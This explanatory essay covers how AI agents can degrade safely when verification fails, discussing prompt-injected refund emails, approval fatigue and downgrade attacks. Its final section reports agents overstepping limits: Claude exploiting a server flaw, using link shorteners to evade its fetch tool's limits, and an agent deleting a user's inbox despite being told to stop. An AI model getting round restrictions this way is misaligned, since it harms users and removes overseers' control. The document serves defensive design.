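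A photographer who signs a picture may not control whether the credential survives. IPTC's *About Metawatch* explains that publishers and the delivery networks that serve their images sometimes strip the information embedded in a picture. A photographer could buy the right camera and sign every picture, and the pictures could still look unverified. Kaye and Dixon, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that missing credentials can count against a picture.

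Signing a picture can expose an anonymous source, even if the signature doesn't contain their legal name. An older version of the C2PA specification allows a signer to use a pseudonym or be completely anonymous, but if one key signs several pictures, anyone can see that the same key-holder or device produced them. A source who has published holiday photographs with that camera could be identified from the match. Removing the credential is often safest for such a source, but a newsroom's agent that refuses unsigned pictures would then discard the evidence.

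Email is a little easier for whistleblowers. They can open a new webmail account, and their messages will pass DMARC because it authenticates only the provider's domain. A rule that accepts only known contacts would still exclude them.

### Limits on actions, with reading left free

Defenders of origin tracking can reply that an agent need not refuse unverified input. Biba's rule, as Narisetty and colleagues apply it to agents, lets an agent read untrusted data but limits what it may do afterwards. Seip and colleagues likewise apply their policies to actions, not to the answer the user sees. The newsroom's agent could read an anonymous tip and give an editor a summary clearly marked as unverified, but it couldn't publish the tip.

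This greatly improves the results in the first example. Suppose only 20 of the 99 unsigned legitimate inputs call for a consequential action, while all 10 hostile ones do. The agent reads everything and asks the user about 30 actions. It uses the other 79 legitimate inputs without asking, and it checks with the user about the 20 instead of discarding them. The protection then depends on the user noticing the 10 bad requests, which is far from certain.

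Reading unverified input also carries some risk, because once an ordinary agent has read one unsigned email, all its later decisions are less trustworthy, even those about signed mail. Using a quarantined model to read the mail, or a separate session for each message, avoids this.

The reply is less convincing for AgentDyn. CaMeL and Progent already let agents read freely and restrict only their actions, yet they blocked most of the work because the tasks consisted largely of actions. An assistant that only answers questions can accept almost any input, but one that shops, pays and edits code will still need to use untrusted values in its actions.

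A designer can reduce the loss by setting stricter limits on actions that can do more harm or are harder to reverse. The employee's assistant might add a meeting from an unsigned email to her calendar and mark it as unconfirmed, but ask her before sending the organiser any documents. A payment would still need to be checked against the approvals database, however the request arrived.

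## Operating when verification is unavailable

The approvals database may be offline when the employee asks her assistant to deal with the travel claims. Similarly, a mail server may be unable to look up the key it needs to check a signature, or a drone may lose Galileo's signal between tall buildings. None of these failures is evidence of an attack, but each prevents the system from completing its check, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the system does next.

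| Response | What the assistant does about the refund | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pays nothing until the database is back | Honest colleagues wait for their money |
| Continue with a warning | Pays, and notes that it found no approval | The money is gone before anyone reads the note |
| Continue with fewer powers | Prepares the payment but can't send it | The work piles up for someone else |
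| Use another source | Looks for an approval signed by the department head | The other source may be weaker, or may have failed too |
| Ask a person | Asks the employee whether to pay | She approves out of habit |

When a system can't complete a verification check, it fails closed if it refuses the action and fails open if it goes ahead anyway. A system that makes a payment but issues a warning still fails open, because the money leaves the account.

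Failing open risks the harm the check was meant to prevent. C2PA's validators, for example, fail open when a certificate's issuer doesn't support revocation queries. The risk of failing closed is losing the service, which can be just as serious. A late refund is only a nuisance, but a drone that switches off its motors when it can't determine its position will crash. A moving machine has to fail closed by taking a controlled action, such as hovering or landing, and it still needs measurements to do that.

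### Navigation without satellites

Pilots already face this problem regularly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has seen jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation increase since February 2022, especially near conflict zones. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), revised in July, gives airlines, controllers and national authorities non-mandatory recommendations for dealing with it.

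Jamming is usually obvious because the receiver loses the satellites. Spoofing is harder to notice, and EASA considers it the greater safety risk. No cockpit alert distinguishes between the two. Crews near affected areas should therefore compare the satellite position with one obtained by other means, compare satellite time with another clock, and be ready to switch to a procedure that doesn't use satellites.

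One of the alternatives is inertial navigation, which starts from a known position and adds up the aircraft's measured movements. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but its errors grow with time. US regulations allow an airliner's inertial system an error of up to 2 nautical miles per hour on 95% of flights lasting up to ten hours. After *t* hours the permitted error is

*E* = 2*t* nautical miles

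or about 11 kilometres after three hours. That is tolerable over an ocean and useless for finding a runway.

Ground stations can correct the drift. Distance measuring equipment (DME) on the aircraft sends a radio pulse to a station and times the reply. A VOR station gives the aircraft's direction from the station, and an instrument landing system guides it down to the runway. EASA wants national authorities to keep such equipment running. Controllers can also follow the aircraft on radar and tell the pilots which way to steer. These older aids don't authenticate their signals either, but they help because an attacker would have to falsify them along with the satellite signals and keep all the signals consistent.

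Ships' officers use a similar fallback. Near land, they can fix the ship's position from radar distances and compass bearings to charted landmarks. Out of sight of land, they can estimate it from speed and heading. If they overlook a one-knot current, the estimate is off by one nautical mile after an hour and six after six hours.

A fallback has to exist before anyone needs it. In April 2024, GPS interference prevented two Finnair flights from landing at Tartu in Estonia, where the approach procedures relied on GPS, and both returned to Helsinki. Finnair suspended the route from 29 April to 31 May so that the airport could set up an approach that didn't need GPS. The airline failed closed, which kept its passengers safe but left them without the route. EASA now asks authorities to review airports with satellite-only approaches. It also asks airlines to check that their backup systems work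 without satellites, and to allow for the extra fuel that longer approaches may need.

A response designed to be safe can also be dangerous when the input is false. A terrain warning system tells pilots to pull up when it calculates that the ground is too close. EASA reports that interference with satellite navigation has set off false warnings, even in cruise, and that some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain warnings take priority over warnings about other aircraft, so a false one could hide a real risk of collision.

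The problems don't always end when the interference does. Some aircraft display a misleading position later in the flight, or can't use satellite navigation again until they land. An agent that reads a hostile email during an outage has a similar problem, because the text stays in its context after the database comes back.

### Fewer powers for the finance assistant

The simplest way for a software agent to keep working without verification is in read-only mode. Claude Code's manual permission system comes close to this. The agent can generally read files freely but may have to ask before changing or moving them (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*). The finance assistant could likewise read the claims, compare them with payroll and prepare the payments for later.

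An agent with read-only access can still cause harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a restricted agent's output can leak secrets, for example through a link with the secret embedded in it, or influence what another agent does later. A summary of the refund email should therefore reach the employee as plain text, and no other agent should treat it as an instruction.

Software can also withhold tools. In one design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model commits to the tools it needs for a task and the controlling program disables all the others. During a database outage, that program could disable the payment tool.

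The action-selector pattern is stricter. The model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. For the refund, the list might let it put the claim in a queue, ask the colleague to resubmit it through the expenses site, or refer it to the employee. A hostile email might make the model choose the wrong action, but none of these actions releases money.

If forty claims arrive during the outage, the assistant can use what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce pattern. A separate quarantined model reads each email and returns only an amount, and ordinary code collects the amounts into a list. A fraudster can lie about their own claim but can't alter anyone else's. When the database is back online, code can check the whole list against it.

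Quarantining the emails also makes recovery easier. The main agent never reads them, so it has no email text to clear from its context when normal operation resumes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) summarises a method by Kravchenko and colleagues that processes untrusted data in a disposable branch of the conversation. The branch returns a checked, structured result, and the system discards the rest.

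All these modes need preparation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating tools in a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. That is probably why so many products prompt the user instead.

### How well people judge requests

Asking the employee to endorse the payment seems like the ideal fallback because she knows what she wanted and can take responsibility for it, but the protection this gives depends on how carefully she decides.

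In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Yan tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond what the user had requested.

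One group had to allow or deny every action and approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. A second group saw only ten actions, because a model had already reviewed the day and allowed the rest. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46.1% of those seven. The model's accurate detection therefore achieved little when a person made the final decision.

The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 such actions without any further decision. This supports a firm company rule for payments rather than one that sends each case back to the employee.

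Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which a real traveller might welcome. Nobody was attacking the assistant, and the participants had no money or files at stake. Yan also added people to the third group after the random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the approval rates.

People who use coding agents at work seem no more careful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence, because most of the commands are probably safe. The test with planted dangerous commands, in which paid testers stopped only 13.6%, is much stronger evidence. According to the Hyrax blog, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.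 The model-based check showed no such decline.

Approval fatigue occurs when people have approved so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may well be higher, since few people like to admit to carelessness. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

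The earlier example of 1,000 inputs left the employee with 30 requests, 20 legitimate and 10 hostile. If she judged them as Yan's first group did, she would approve about 19 of the legitimate requests and 4 of the hostile ones. If she did only as well as Anthropic's testers, she would approve 8 or 9 of the hostile ones. Neither experiment matches her situation exactly, but both suggest that her approval is weak protection for a payment.

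In August 2026, Anthropic made its model-based check the default for most individual and team subscribers. If the check blocks an action three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code asks the user instead. In Anthropic's test, asking the user was a much weaker check than using the model. A user who has just seen several blocked actions may be more alert than the testers were, but nobody seems to have measured this.

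### What a request should show

Many approval requests give the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request was uninformative. The paper gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

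Plain language alone isn't enough, though. Yan's participants saw a clear description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and still approved many that nobody had requested. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request also make clear whether the action is reversible, and that it separate what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For the refund, it might read:

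> Pay €640 to the account ending 2207?
> The account number comes from the email, but payroll lists a different account.
> The approvals database is offline, so nobody has confirmed this claim.
> You can't recall the payment once it's sent.

Code should fill in these facts from the system's own records, because a request the model writes may repeat the false information that misled it. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to reject one action without ruling out the whole approach, so the employee needs one button to wait for the database and another to reject the claim. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, and ten approved refunds in a row may only mean that the employee is tired.

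If the employee knows only what the email says, she can't tell a genuine claim from a false one any better than the assistant can, however well the request to her is worded. Her endorsement adds evidence when she remembers the trip or phones the department head on a number she already has.

### Attacks that force the fallback

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to stop the system from checking one. Whoever interfered with GPS near Tartu didn't need to forge a landing signal to close the route. Wang and colleagues jammed a Galileo receiver to prepare it for their replayed signal.

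Web browsers once had a similar weakness. If an encrypted connection failed, many tried again with an older protocol, because some servers supported nothing newer. In 2014, three Google researchers published an attack called POODLE, in which an attacker on the network made the newer connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, a 1990s protocol with a known kind of flaw. The attacker could then recover parts of the encrypted traffic. Browser makers responded by removing SSL 3.0.

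To see why this matters so much, suppose the assistant pays no false claims when the database is working and 40% of them when it is offline and the employee decides. If the database is offline 1% of the time and false claims arrive at random, the assistant pays 0.4% of them. An attacker who can cause the outage gets the 40% rate. If *p*₁ is the attack success rate in normal operation and *p*₂ the rate in the degraded mode, the attacker who can choose between them achieves

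*p* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂)

so a rarely used fallback needs as much protection as the normal mode.

A designer can guard against this by making sure that the loss of evidence never gives the agent more freedom. Let *A*(*E*) be the set of actions the system permits when it has evidence *E*. The rule is

if *E*′ ⊆ *E*, then *A*(*E*′) ⊆ *A*(*E*)

For this purpose, *E* can include evidence against a payment only if losing that evidence in an outage wouldn't cause the payment to be approved. The simplest way to ensure this is to require positive proof, such as an entry in the approvals database, and to treat a missing check the same as a failed one. An email with a broken signature is then treated like one that was never signed, so an attacker gains nothing by breaking the signature.

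Asking the employee can violate this rule without anyone noticing. The assistant refuses to pay the false claim when the database is working, because the database contains no approval for it, but her click can release the same payment when the database is offline. A safer fallback would let her endorse a calendar entry on her own but still require the department head to confirm a refund through a channel that doesn't depend on the database.

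The attacker can still delay payments to honest colleagues, because no permission rule can get them paid while the evidence is missing. An office that can't tolerate long delays therefore needs a second, independent record of approvals.

### Agents that work around restrictions

A degraded mode is also useless if the agent can leave it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

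Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it investigated its own models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company published neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases show that a model can treat a restriction as an obstacle, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

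Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Instructions to stop or ask first are therefore not a dependable fallback, so code outside the model has to withhold the tool or hold the action until someone approves it. Anthropic took this approach after its own investigation by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably caught such behaviour.
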